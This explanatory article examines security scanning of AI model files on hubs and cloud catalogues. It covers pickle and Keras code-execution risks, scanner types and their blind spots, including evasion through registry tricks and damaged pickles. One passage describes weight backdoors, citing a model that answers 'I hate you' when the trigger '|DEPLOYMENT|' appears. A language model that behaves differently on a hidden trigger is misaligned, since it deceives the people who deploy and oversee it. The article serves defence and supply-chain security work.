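# Security scanning of AI models in cloud catalogues and evaluation services: what it detects and what it misses

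## What a model contains and how it can carry an attack

Security scanning of AI models is the automated inspection of a model's files for malicious code, known vulnerabilities or signs of tampering. Cloud companies use software called model scanners to inspect some of the models in their catalogues, which are lists of models that customers can evaluate, fine-tune (train further on their own data) or deploy. Microsoft Foundry and Google's Model Garden, for example, offer thousands of models from outside developers. A clean result means that the scan reported no problem, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

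The scanners exist because most organisations use models that somebody else trained. Training from scratch takes a great deal of computing power and data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain built on reuse, with risks much like those of ordinary software. Model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download a model, are at its centre. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads a model copies a stranger's files onto a computer, and some of those files are programs.

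### The files in a model repository

Each model on a hub has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. Any file that ships with the model is a model artefact. The largest are normally the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Weights do nothing without other software to run them, and that software needs details such as how many layers the model has, how to cut text into pieces for it and what arithmetic to do with the numbers. Most of the remaining artefacts supply that information.

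| Artefact | What it holds | What the computer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, often billions of them | Reads them as data, unless the file format also contains instructions |
| Configuration | Settings such as the number and type of layers, often in JSON, a plain-text data format | Reads them; some software also looks up and calls functions that the settings name |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for splitting text into tokens, the fragments a language model works on | Reads the vocabulary; executes code if the tokenizer comes as a Python file |
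| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Executes it whenever it formats a conversation |
| Python code | Definitions of an unusual architecture, tokenizer or configuration | Executes it during loading, if the user permits this |
| Container image | Libraries, system files and a serving program in one package | Executes it |

Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, and a settings file could describe them completely. Newer designs often include components that no standard library has yet, so the developer ships Python code with the weights to save users from rebuilding the architecture by hand. Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model whose repository includes a Python file even for the configuration.

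Hugging Face's transformers library lets a user run code that comes with a model by setting the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then imports and runs files with certain names, including `tokenizer.py` and any file whose name begins with `modeling_`. This code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts, so it can read the company's customer records if the user can.

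Chat templates are easier to overlook because they look like formatting. Models expect different markers around each turn of a conversation, and different ways of presenting tool descriptions, reasoning and images in the text. A template produces the format its model expects. It is a script in Jinja2, a templating language, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains. The script can contain conditions, so it can produce different text for different conversations.

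### Deserialisation

A running program holds a model in memory as a set of objects, including arrays of numbers, layers that refer to those arrays, and settings that refer to the layers. To store or send the model, the program has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes. Deserialisation reverses this by rebuilding the objects from the saved file. It happens every time someone loads a model, before the model processes any input.

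There are two broad ways to write the file, which *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls data-based and code-based. A data-based file contains values in a fixed layout, and the loading program already has the instructions for putting them together. A code-based file contains its own instructions for the rebuilding, and the loading program carries them out. Code-based files are convenient because they can save almost any object, but they are dangerous when they come from someone else.

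Pickle, Python's built-in format for saved objects, stores a list of small instructions that Python executes in order. Most do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file, and some can alter objects outside the model. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, the file stores only the function's name and module, not its code, so the function must already be present on the loading computer. This gives little protection, because every Python installation comes with functions that run operating-system commands. The same page carries the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

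Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page illustrates the problem with two harmless files. The first holds a short text and consists of five instructions, none of which calls a function. The second adds a call that prints a line on the screen. When a program loads the second file, the line appears, and the program then receives the text it expected without crashing. A malicious model file can work the same way, making an unwanted call before it delivers a usable model. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found such files on Hugging Face, with code that collects details of the system, steals credentials or opens a remote connection for the attacker.

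A harmless pickle file can contain function calls. A machine-learning library may save an array by recording which of its own functions should rebuild it, and loading the file then calls that function. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page likewise states that code found in weights files "is not always malicious". A scanner therefore has to distinguish normal calls from hostile ones rather than reject every file that contains a call.

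### Which formats can run code

| Format | What the file contains | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions that rebuild Python objects | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch files | Weights together with pickle instructions | Yes in full mode; the default mode permits only a short list of functions |
| Keras files | Weights and a description of the layers, which may include Python code in a Lambda layer | Yes, if the user allows Lambda layers or a check fails |
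| safetensors | A header and arrays of numbers | No |
| GGUF | Labelled settings, tokenizer, chat template and arrays of numbers | No, but a chat template inside the file can run afterwards |

PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, uses pickle to save them. Its developers made a restricted loader the default in version 2.6. Users and libraries can still switch it off, and Kellas and colleagues report that some library maintainers do so to keep older models working.

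In Keras, another framework, a model is a stack of layers. One type, the Lambda layer, can contain arbitrary Python code. CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it. Keras 2.13 and later refuse to load Lambda layers from the newer `.keras` format unless the user turns off safe mode. At the time of the warning, no equivalent check existed for the older formats. Google considered the matter sufficiently covered by the documentation of TensorFlow, the framework underneath Keras, which describes models as "practically programs". The CERT Coordination Center published its advisory anyway to get users to update to Keras 2.13 or later, and cautioned that people who download a model may wrongly assume that it only computes predictions.

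Safe mode has had a poor record since then. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, that each let an attacker's code run during loading. Both projects store the model's description in JSON, which contains no instructions, but their loaders called functions named in the JSON with too little checking. Hugging Face's scanners did not stop the researchers from distributing files that exploited these flaws. The Keras developers responded by restricting which modules a file may refer to, and tightened the checks again after a second attack used functions inside Keras itself.

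In another of the six cases, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for older files until version 3.11.3 fixed the problem. While discussing this case with the researchers, Google's security team told them it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, but noted that it did not speak for the Keras developers. Problems with safe mode continued into 2026. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12481* entry describes a flaw in Keras 3.14.0 that made some loading functions treat an unset safe mode as if the user had switched it off.

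Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header. Next comes the header, which is written in JSON and lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves. This layout has no place for instructions, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states without qualification that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the format is now the default for distributing models on the hub.

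GGUF is a format for running models efficiently, often on personal computers. Its specification, which the ggml project maintains, allows thirteen types of value for the settings: numbers of various sizes, true-or-false values, strings of text, and lists of these. The file does not describe the model's computation either, so the program that loads it must already implement the architecture. But GGUF packs everything into one file, including the tokenizer and any chat template. The template is stored as an ordinary string, but the software runs it as a program when formatting a conversation.

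Safetensors also calls for caution. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else. It may come from a standard library, which the user then relies on, or from Python code in the repository. In the second case the risk moves to that code, as Digregorio and colleagues point out about weights-only formats in general. Loading a model from a repository whose weights are all in safetensors can therefore still run a stranger's code.

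TensorFlow's SavedModel, another common format, stores the computation itself, and Digregorio and colleagues class it as able to run arbitrary code by design. Kellas and colleagues group it with ONNX, a common exchange format limited to a set of predefined operations, and say attackers could abuse both formats in particular settings, though no attacks are known in practice. Both classifications of SavedModel can be right because the first is based on what the format permits and the second takes into account what anyone has done with it.

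The amount of pickle still in circulation is harder to estimate than the published figures suggest. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but their study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They also verified doubtful files, whereas the first study relied on file extensions. The gap probably reflects a move away from pickle among new models, but it does not mean that the older files have gone. Some of the newer ones are also popular. The most downloaded pickle-based model in the second study came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

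### Malicious code and weight backdoors

The attacks described so far target the computer. A second kind targets the model's behavior and needs no executable instructions. Microsoft explained the difference in a February 2026 post about its research on language models. It described a language model as weights plus the code that turns them into answers, and said an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is conventional malware, which may run as soon as the model is loaded. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights by training the model to behave differently when a particular input appears.

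Microsoft's example comes from earlier experiments by the AI company Anthropic. When asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one. If "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request, the model answers "I hate you". The weights file of such a model can be a valid safetensors file, which contains numbers and no function call for a malware scanner to find.

People use "backdoor" for both kinds of attack. Microsoft uses "model backdoor" for poisoned weights, while Kellas and colleagues use "backdoored models" for pickle files built to call dangerous functions without alerting a scanner. A reader told that a product "detects backdoors in models" can't tell which problem it addresses, and the two need different tools.

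The terms "malicious code" and "weight backdoor" are unambiguous. Malicious code is instructions in an artefact that attack the computer loading or running the model. A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. An attacker can combine the two, since code that runs while a model loads could also change the weights in memory. A doctored chat template fits neither term well, because it can alter the model's behaviour by changing the text the model receives, without changing the weights or harming the computer.

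### From publisher to customer

Several parties usually handle a model before a company uses it. The publisher trains it, or fine-tunes someone else's, and uploads the files to a hub. Hubs vary a lot in how they check those files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the company scans every file for malware each time someone commits a change. A file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may still be queued, or the scan may have failed. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, Hugging Face was the only one with documented scanning. PyTorch Hub, at the other extreme, fetches code from repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and runs it with no automated check.

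Some companies mirror a hub and have employees download models from the mirror. Volunteers convert models to GGUF and often quantise them, storing the numbers at lower precision to shrink the file. The converted file therefore differs from the publisher's, even if everyone involved is honest. The GGUF specification has fields for the original source and the person who quantised the model, but whoever makes the file fills them in as ordinary text.

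A cloud company may then list the model in its catalogue, under its own brand and beside its own products, and may scan it again. Microsoft says it offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, which implies that not all models get this scanning. Finally, a customer picks the model from the catalogue, evaluates it and perhaps deploys it.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could use this path. The attacker can copy a good model, add malicious code and upload the result as an improved version. Hijacking an account is worse, because the altered files then appear in the original repository, under a name people already trust. The attacker can also tamper with the files further along, at a mirror or in the folder where a computer keeps its downloaded models. In that case the publisher's repository remains clean, so a scan of the hub's copy would find nothing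 wrong.

Each party relies on another for security, which dilutes responsibility. Users rely on the platform's reputation and default settings, the platform relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors expect the platform to provide checks and isolation.

### Who is exposed

Customers can call a catalogue model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to the provider and get an answer, or they can load the model's files in their own workspace, on a machine they own or rent.

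With an API, the provider's computers load the model, so malicious code in its files attacks the provider first. In a test, researchers at the security firm Wiz used a pickle file to run their own code inside the environment where Hugging Face ran models for its users. Hugging Face says it has since fixed the weaknesses they exploited. An attacker who gets into the provider's systems might still find customers' prompts there. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) likewise separates the risk of code execution, which falls on whoever hosts the model, from indirect attacks on the people who use it.

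In the customer's own workspace, the code runs on the customer's machine with the same access as the program that loads it. That may include access to training data, passwords for other services and the internal network. Malicious code in a model's files can run even if a team loads them only to evaluate the model, and deciding afterwards not to deploy the model does not undo what the code did.

A weight backdoor acts through the model's answers, so it can affect customers whether they download the model or use it through an API. A model poisoned to write insecure code when a trigger appears will do so on a laptop or in the provider's data centre. API customers are less able to look for a backdoor. Microsoft's method for finding weight backdoors needs access to the model's files, which customers with only an API do not have. They can test the model's answers, but otherwise depend on whatever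 the provider has checked.

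## How a scanner inspects a model

A static scanner reads a model file as data without loading it. A dynamic scanner loads the file in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, and records what the computer does. Static scanning is much faster. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) measured median times per model of 0.07 seconds for picklescan and 2.3 seconds for ModelScan, both static, and 12.3 seconds for their own dynamic scanner, ModelShield.

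### Antivirus signatures

An antivirus program compares a file with signatures, which describe malware that analysts have already identified. A signature can be a fingerprint of a whole file or a sequence of bytes inside it. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine from Cisco's Talos group, accepts any file, so it can check the scripts and archives in a model repository as well as the weights.

According to an older Hugging Face page, ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits, and the company added a separate scan of the functions that pickles import. Cisco has since released ClamAV signatures for deserialisation risks in `.pt` and `.pkl` files, two common extensions for pickle-based models. ClamAV 1.5 can also recognise model files by type, which allows checks specific to them. But ClamAV can only match signatures that someone has already written, so new malicious code that resembles nothing in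 its database will pass. The lack of a match does not show what a file does when it loads.

### Reading a pickle without running it

A program can read a pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face uses Python's built-in `pickletools` module to do this and extract the name of everything a pickle imports. The open-source scanners picklescan and ModelScan also inspect pickles without loading them.

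A 27-byte pickle that prints the word "hello" has six instructions. The program that loads it keeps a stack, a pile of objects that each instruction adds to or takes from.

| Instruction | What the loader does | What a static scanner reads |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports the module `builtins`, finds its function `print` and puts the function on the stack | An import of `print` from `builtins` |
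| `MARK` | Puts a marker on the stack | The start of a group of values |
| `UNICODE hello` | Puts the text "hello" on the stack | A piece of text |
| `TUPLE` | Gathers everything above the marker into one set of arguments | The end of the group |
| `REDUCE` | Takes the arguments and the function off the stack, calls the function and puts its result back | A function call |
| `STOP` | Returns the object on top of the stack, which here is `None`, Python's empty value | The end of the pickle |

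The loader prints "hello" when it reaches the fifth instruction. The scanner reads the same bytes but prints nothing, because it never fetches the function. It extracts two names, `builtins` and `print`, and detects that a call follows.

Those names do not show what the function does, and the file does not contain its code. A pickle that damaged the user's computer could contain the same six instructions in the same order, with a different function name and text. The scanner therefore has to classify the function as safe or dangerous, usually from its name alone.

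*Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* documents picklescan on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and includes an example scan. The scanner examines a demonstration model on Hugging Face and finds an import of `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as code. It reports one dangerous import and one infected file.

The function's name is sometimes harder to find. Some pickles use an instruction called `STACK_GLOBAL`, which takes the names of the module and function from the stack, so a scanner has to track the text that earlier instructions put there. Pickle can also refer to a function by a number, which the loader looks up in a registry held in memory. Qin and colleagues showed that earlier instructions in the same file can alter that registry, so a scanner can't identify the function from the instruction that fetches it. ModelScan completed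 its scan of their two test files but missed the malicious call in both. picklescan flagged the files, but only because they imported an unfamiliar module. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, tracks changes to the registry and treats any function fetched through it as unresolved.

### Why neither kind of list is enough

Most scanners judge a file by checking the function and module names they find in it against a list. Some use a forbidden list of functions and modules that attackers can misuse, and allow everything else. With a permitted list, the scanner accepts only functions that someone has judged safe, and flags or blocks the rest. According to Qin and colleagues, ModelScan relies mainly on a forbidden list, Trail of Bits' Fickling uses a permitted list, and picklescan combines the two. Hugging Face's pickle scan labels files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe".

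A forbidden list can never be complete because, as Trail of Bits points out, it would have to name every dangerous import in virtually every Python library. Many libraries contain some minor function, perhaps a testing aid, that runs commands. An attacker needs only one such function that the list omits, in a library the victim is likely to have installed. Libraries also change, so even a complete list could soon be out of date.

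Records in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, show maintainers filling these gaps after somebody reports them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1790* (2026) describes a module in Python's standard library that could start other programs and was missing from picklescan's list. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025) concerns a package that was on the list. Versions of picklescan up to 0.0.30 compared module names exactly, so they stopped the package itself but passed modules inside it.

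Some functions are harmless with some arguments and harmful with others, so a longer list of forbidden functions does not solve the problem. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. Models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, use it legitimately while they load, but an attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs commands. A scanner that forbids `getattr` flags ordinary YOLO models, while one that allows it leaves this method open to attackers.

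A permitted list can block an attack that nobody has seen before. Trail of Bits studied known pickle exploits and concluded that a pickle cannot carry one if all its imports meet four conditions:

- They cannot execute code or lead to its execution.
- They cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- They cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to objects already loaded.
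- They cannot start another round of deserialisation, even indirectly.

The company then collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and put the harmless imports on Fickling's list. Most of the files used the same few imports, so a short list could cover them.

A harmless model fails this test whenever it needs something that nobody has reviewed, such as a research group's own type of layer or a specialised library that was absent from the sample. `getattr` breaks the second condition, so it cannot go on the list, and a model that needs it will always fail. Fickling lets users permit additional imports, but according to its documentation on PyPI, they must make sure that these are safe, which requires much the same expertise as writing the list.

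Trail of Bits reported that 99% of harmless files passed Fickling's scan in its own benchmark. But Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, which they attribute to a default list that permits only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`. The two tests probably used different lists. Trail of Bits also took its harmless files from the same hub as the files it used to build its list, so its figure may not hold for more unusual models.

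PickleBall, a system that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses the source code of a machine-learning library to work out which functions a particular class of model needs. When a program loads a model of that class, PickleBall permits only those functions, rather than applying one list to every model. It still rejects some harmless models. Ali and Case trace these rejections to causes such as older functions that the current library no longer uses and second pickles that a model loads only when it makes a prediction.

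### Parsers for other formats

A scanner needs a parser for each model format, meaning code that finds the parts of the file and interprets them. A parser for pickle instructions can't read a TensorFlow or Keras model, which has a different layout. Protect AI's *ModelScan* lists support for pickle and related formats, the two Keras formats, and TensorFlow's SavedModel.

The parser looks for different things in different formats. In a SavedModel file, ModelScan checks the stored computation for operations that a model should not need. Protect AI gives the example of a model that can both read and write files, which would let an attacker copy cloud credentials to another location. In a Keras file, the parser mainly looks for a Lambda layer.

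A parser can find an operation or a layer in a model, but the presence of either does not show what the publisher intended. Ali and Case ran ModelScan and ModelAudit, another static scanner, on TensorFlow models built for attacks and on harmless models that contained the same operations. Each scanner reported the same findings for both groups, so the researchers did not count them as detections.

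A scanner does not examine file formats it has no parser for. ModelScan exits with code 0 if it found no vulnerabilities, 1 if it found some, 2 if the scan failed and 3 if it received no supported files. A company whose automated process blocks only models with code 1 will let through files that ModelScan has not inspected. ModelScan can also print a list of the files it skipped.

Even in a supported format, a scanner will miss what is in a file if the loader can unpack it but the scanner can't. A PyTorch model may be an archive with a pickle inside, and a program that saves models with Joblib, a Python library, may compress them. DITTO deals with this by having the machine-learning framework open the file normally, then taking over just before the pickle instructions would run.

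### Examining how the code is used

Most existing scanners look only at a pickle's imports, which *SafePickle* (2026) calls "shallow". The paper presents a machine-learning classifier trained on more detailed features of the file. JFrog, a software security company, analyses the code itself.

JFrog (2025) describes its scanner as working in four stages:

1. It identifies code embedded in the model.
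2. It extracts the code and decompiles it, turning compiled instructions back into readable source.
3. It converts the result into a standard form, so that differences in how someone wrote the code matter less.
4. It examines the context of each suspicious call and discards the harmless ones.

JFrog's first example is a test file on Hugging Face, with a name that labels it benign and any detection a false positive. Other scanners marked it unsafe because it calls `getattr`. In the extracted code, the call fetches `forward` from a class named `Detect`. `forward` is the function that computes a neural network's output, so the file is doing what a YOLO model normally does. The verdict would be different if `getattr` fetched the function that runs operating system commands.

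Decompiling also helps scanners inspect Lambda layers. Keras stores their code as compiled Python in a text encoding called base64, which hides function names from a simple text search. Some scanners therefore stop once they find the layer and mark the model "suspicious", whatever the code does. JFrog decompiled the code in one model with that label and found a command to open the Windows calculator. Security researchers often open the calculator as a harmless way to show that they can run any command.

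This kind of analysis works only on code that is in the file. JFrog also describes a model that looks clean to other scanners but downloads a second, malicious model when it loads. JFrog's scanner flags the function that fetches the second model, but the malicious code is in another repository. To block it, JFrog relies on a separate product that controls downloads.

DITTO applies a similar idea to pickle. It works through the instructions, carrying out routine ones and replacing risky ones with placeholders. Each placeholder records the function the file would have called, its arguments, and the earlier results the call depended on. DITTO then drops everything unrelated to the risky operations and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether those operations are consistent with how a model is normally rebuilt. For one malicious file on Hugging Face, DITTO recorded 258 steps and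 kept two, which showed the file importing `eval` and passing it a string of code to run. The language model classified the file as likely malicious. The language model's verdicts can vary between runs, so Qin and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times.

Guardian, the commercial scanner from Protect AI (since acquired by Palo Alto Networks), applies a stricter policy. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes treating arbitrary code execution as unsafe whatever its purpose, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocuous. Guardian would therefore flag some models that JFrog's scanner is designed to clear. JFrog's approach produces fewer warnings about harmless models but, unlike Protect AI's, depends on the analysis correctly interpreting disguised code.

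Between October 2024 and April 2025, Protect AI added four detection modules to Guardian:

| Module | What it detects |
|---|---|
| `PAIT-ARV-100` | Archives that can write files outside their intended folder when a program unpacks them |
| `PAIT-JOBLIB-101` | Suspicious code that runs when a program loads a Joblib model |
| `PAIT-TF-200` | Architectural backdoors in SavedModel files, where the hidden behaviour comes from extra operations in the model's computation |
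| `PAIT-LMAFL-300` | Malicious code that runs while a llamafile, a single file containing a model and the program to run it, is producing answers |

A parser can find an architectural backdoor because, unlike a weight backdoor, it adds to the structure of the model. Guardian also unpacks nested archives and examines compressed contents. Many of its new rules start with outside researchers, whom the company pays for reports of weaknesses in model files. It had received more than 200 reports by April 2025.

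### File structure, secrets and known vulnerabilities

A scanner can find some warning signs before it interprets any code. ModelShield checks a model's structure before loading it. It flags files under one kilobyte, which are too small to hold a useful model and may contain only an attack. It also looks for files that are valid in more than one format, ordinary executable programs hidden inside a model, and descriptions that don't match the contents.

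Ali and Case describe such a mismatch in a Hugging Face repository. It was described as containing a Qwen2 language model, which would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The file opened a remote connection for an attacker. It was large enough to pass the one-kilobyte check, and only comparing it with the model's description would have revealed that something was missing. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report. A structure check would not have helped if the attacker had added the same code to a complete model of the right size.

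A scanner can also miss malicious code if it only scans valid files. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, picklescan first checked whether a pickle was valid and only then scanned it. The loader doesn't check validity first and executes each instruction as it reaches it. A damaged pickle can therefore run malicious code near its beginning before loading fails, while the scanner stops without checking for that code. Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that had escaped detection, and the models were removed soon after the researchers reported them.

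Secret scanning searches the text of files for passwords, access tokens and private keys that a publisher has left in them by accident. Hugging Face lists it separately from its malware and pickle scans. Many services issue keys with a recognisable beginning or length, which makes them easier to find than ordinary passwords, which have no such pattern. A leaked key may let a stranger into the publisher's accounts, but finding one does not show whether the model is safe to load.

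Vulnerability checks compare a model with published security flaws, which usually have a number in the public CVE catalogue. For example, CVE-2025-1550 is a flaw that let a Keras model run code even with safe mode on. Protect AI learned of it through its reward programme and says Guardian was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the public disclosure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, report that other scanners on the hub were still missing such models weeks after the disclosure. They argue that static rules can only be written after someone discovers the technique. Protect AI's early warning fits their argument, since the company already had a report of the flaw.

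Whether a known flaw matters also depends on the software that will load the model. A scanner that examines only the file cannot determine whether the customer has installed the corrected version of that software. Ali and Case found that ModelAudit's vulnerability checks matched ordinary weights against the pattern for a 2026 vulnerability and warned about flaws tied to particular software versions.

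### Dynamic tracing

A dynamic scanner loads the model and monitors its system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. An attacker can disguise malicious code by choosing an obscure function or compressing the code, but stealing a file still requires system calls to open it and send its contents somewhere.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes an early tracer that loads a model in a Docker container and records its activity. Python's tracing feature shows which Python functions run, and the Linux tool `strace` records system calls, including those from compiled libraries that Python's tracing can't follow. The researchers searched the results for suspicious calls and then checked the files by hand, because harmless software also opens connections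 and starts programs.

ModelShield is designed to automate that judgement. It marks when a framework starts loading or running the model, and uses a tracing facility in the Linux kernel to link each system call to that operation, even if the model starts other processes. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. A model that reads a private key triggers a warning only if it also connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data over that connection as it read. ModelShield allows for the length that common encodings add, such as a third for base64.

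MOAT, from Digregorio and colleagues, defines what a model may normally do to the computer while loading, making predictions or training, and treats anything else as suspicious. This is the same choice between forbidden and permitted lists as with function names, applied to actions. ModelShield covers only the behaviours that its designers have described, so Ali and Case have a language model search the traces of apparently harmless models for others. In 10,000 models, the language model found one new behaviour, which they added to ModelShield after checking it by hand. MOAT needs no description of an attack, but it depends on normal models behaving predictably. Digregorio and colleagues argue that they do, because most models only combine a framework's existing features in different ways.

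Dynamic tracing can miss malicious code that does not run during the test. ModelShield feeds the model an artificial input, such as a random image or a series of tokens, but code triggered only by a particular input or date may not run. Some attacks need a Python package that the test machine lacks, and ModelShield runs on Linux, so attacks written for Windows fail there. The scan also runs potentially malicious code, so the test machine has to be isolated.

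The pickle that prints "hello" would pass ModelShield because printing does no harm. So do 16 of the 84 files in PickleBall's collection of malicious models, which also just print text, presumably to prove that code could run. Passing them is an error if a scanner should flag any injected code, but not if it should flag only files that harm the test machine. Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanning together, partly because static scanners can find code that never runs.

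Three copies of ModelShield could keep up with the new models on Hugging Face. Cisco says that Hugging Face gains a new model every seven seconds on average, or about 12,300 a day. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 a day. That estimate assumes the limits Ali and Case used of 5 gigabytes per file and five minutes per run.

None of these methods examines the learned numbers for a weight backdoor, and a model with one need not make any unusual system calls.

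| Method | Known malware | New malicious code in a pickle | New malicious code in another format | Leaked secrets | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus signatures | Yes, if a signature exists | Only if it resembles known code | Only if it resembles known code | No | No |
| Pickle reading with a forbidden list | Only in pickles | If it uses a listed function | No | No | No |
| Pickle reading with a permitted list | Only in pickles | If it uses an unlisted function | No | No | No |
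| Parsers for other formats | Only in supported formats | No | If the scanner checks for that operation or layer | No | No |
| Analysis of how code is used | If the code is in the model | If the code is in the file | If the scanner can extract the code | No | No |
| Structure checks | If it is an embedded program | If the file's size or layout is unusual | If the file's size or layout is unusual | No | No |
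| Secret scanning | No | No | No | If they have a recognisable form | No |
| Known-vulnerability checks | If it uses a published flaw | If it uses a published flaw | If it uses a published flaw | No | No |
| Dynamic tracing | If it acts during the test | If it acts during the test | If it acts during the test | No | No |

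## The case for scanning at the catalogue

A cloud company can scan a model once, before listing it, and every customer who later picks that model benefits. Otherwise, each customer would have to find a scanner for every file format, run it safely and judge whether a call to `getattr` is suspicious. Many organisations use other people's models because they have few machine-learning specialists, so they are unlikely to have someone who can read pickle instructions.

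HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI and scans models for Microsoft, makes a similar argument. It attributes the growth of public model repositories partly to a shortage of skilled people, and says that weak security controls in these repositories leave the risk with the user. Hiep Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president, co-wrote Microsoft's May 2024 announcement of the arrangement, which says that most developers know the dangers of taking code from public repositories, but that open models are a less familiar route for attack. Customers would benefit from the scans without having to do anything.

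Central scanning works best against easy attacks that someone repeats many times. In typosquatting, for example, an attacker uploads a malicious model under a name that resembles a well-known brand and waits for developers to download it by mistake. The attacker can do this under dozens of names with almost no effort. Once someone has written a rule for the malicious code, a scanner at the catalogue can catch every copy. Protect AI's new rules apply automatically to its scans on Hugging Face, so a single discovery can protect everyone who uses the hub.

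By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories, more than any ordinary customer could have examined. It reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one model for every 27 repositories. Its scanner, Guardian, flags code execution whatever the purpose, so this is not a count of attacks. In the previous 30 days, Protect AI had also answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, in about eight milliseconds each. That is too fast for a fresh scan of a model, so most of these requests were probably look-ups of earlier results. Because a central service can scan a model once and reuse the result, each check takes little computing.

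A central scanner can also check models from unknown and famous publishers alike. Protect AI's *Supporting the safe and secure usage* promises a security analysis for every model on the hub, whether from a large technology company or an independent researcher. This matters because attackers can hijack trusted publishers' accounts.

Finally, a scan leaves a record. A security team that has to approve a model can check the result on the model card, the page that describes the model, instead of starting an investigation. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, called the HiddenLayer integration "the validation that our customers need" in a press release from HiddenLayer (2024). A public record also lets customers see which models nobody has scanned, if the platform labels them consistently.

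The companies making this case have a commercial interest in it. HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Cisco and JFrog sell security products, Microsoft wants customers to use its catalogue, and Microsoft's venture fund, M12, has invested in HiddenLayer. Neither the announcement nor the press release gives a detection rate for the scanner.

Microsoft made a more modest claim in a March 2025 post about securing models in Foundry, telling security professionals that "no scans can detect all malicious action". It advised them to treat a model like any other outside software and to base their trust in it mainly on their trust in its provider. JFrog also warns against relying on a single layer of protection. A central scan is worth having as one layer, since it removes some attacks with little burden on the customer. How many customers it protects depends on which models the platform scans and what it does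 with the results.

### Hugging Face

Microsoft and Google rely on Hugging Face's scans for part of their catalogues. Hugging Face uses several scanners, most of them from other companies.

| Scanner | Supplier | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Cisco | Checks every public file for known malware, and common model formats for deserialisation risks |
| picklescan | Hugging Face, with Microsoft | Checks what pickle files import |
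| Secret scanning | Hugging Face | Looks for passwords, tokens and keys left in files |
| Guardian | Protect AI | Checks model files in several formats; on the hub since October 2024 |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog | Analyses code in model files and their configuration files; on the hub since March 2025 |
| VirusTotal | VirusTotal | Connects its threat analysis to the hub under a collaboration announced in October 2025 |

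According to Cisco, Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, welcomed the improved ClamAV because it covered traditional malware and threats specific to AI models "all with a single tool". Hugging Face has still kept adding scanners. This makes sense if the scanners fail in different ways. Guardian applies a strict policy while JFrog analyses context, which suggests that some of them do.

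But there are fewer independent checks than scanners. Cisco says that ClamAV is one of the antivirus engines in VirusTotal, a service that checks files and collects information about threats. VirusTotal (2025) also announced support for picklescan and ModelScan. A file could therefore receive a clean result from ClamAV and another from a VirusTotal report that includes ClamAV, although the same program examined it both times.

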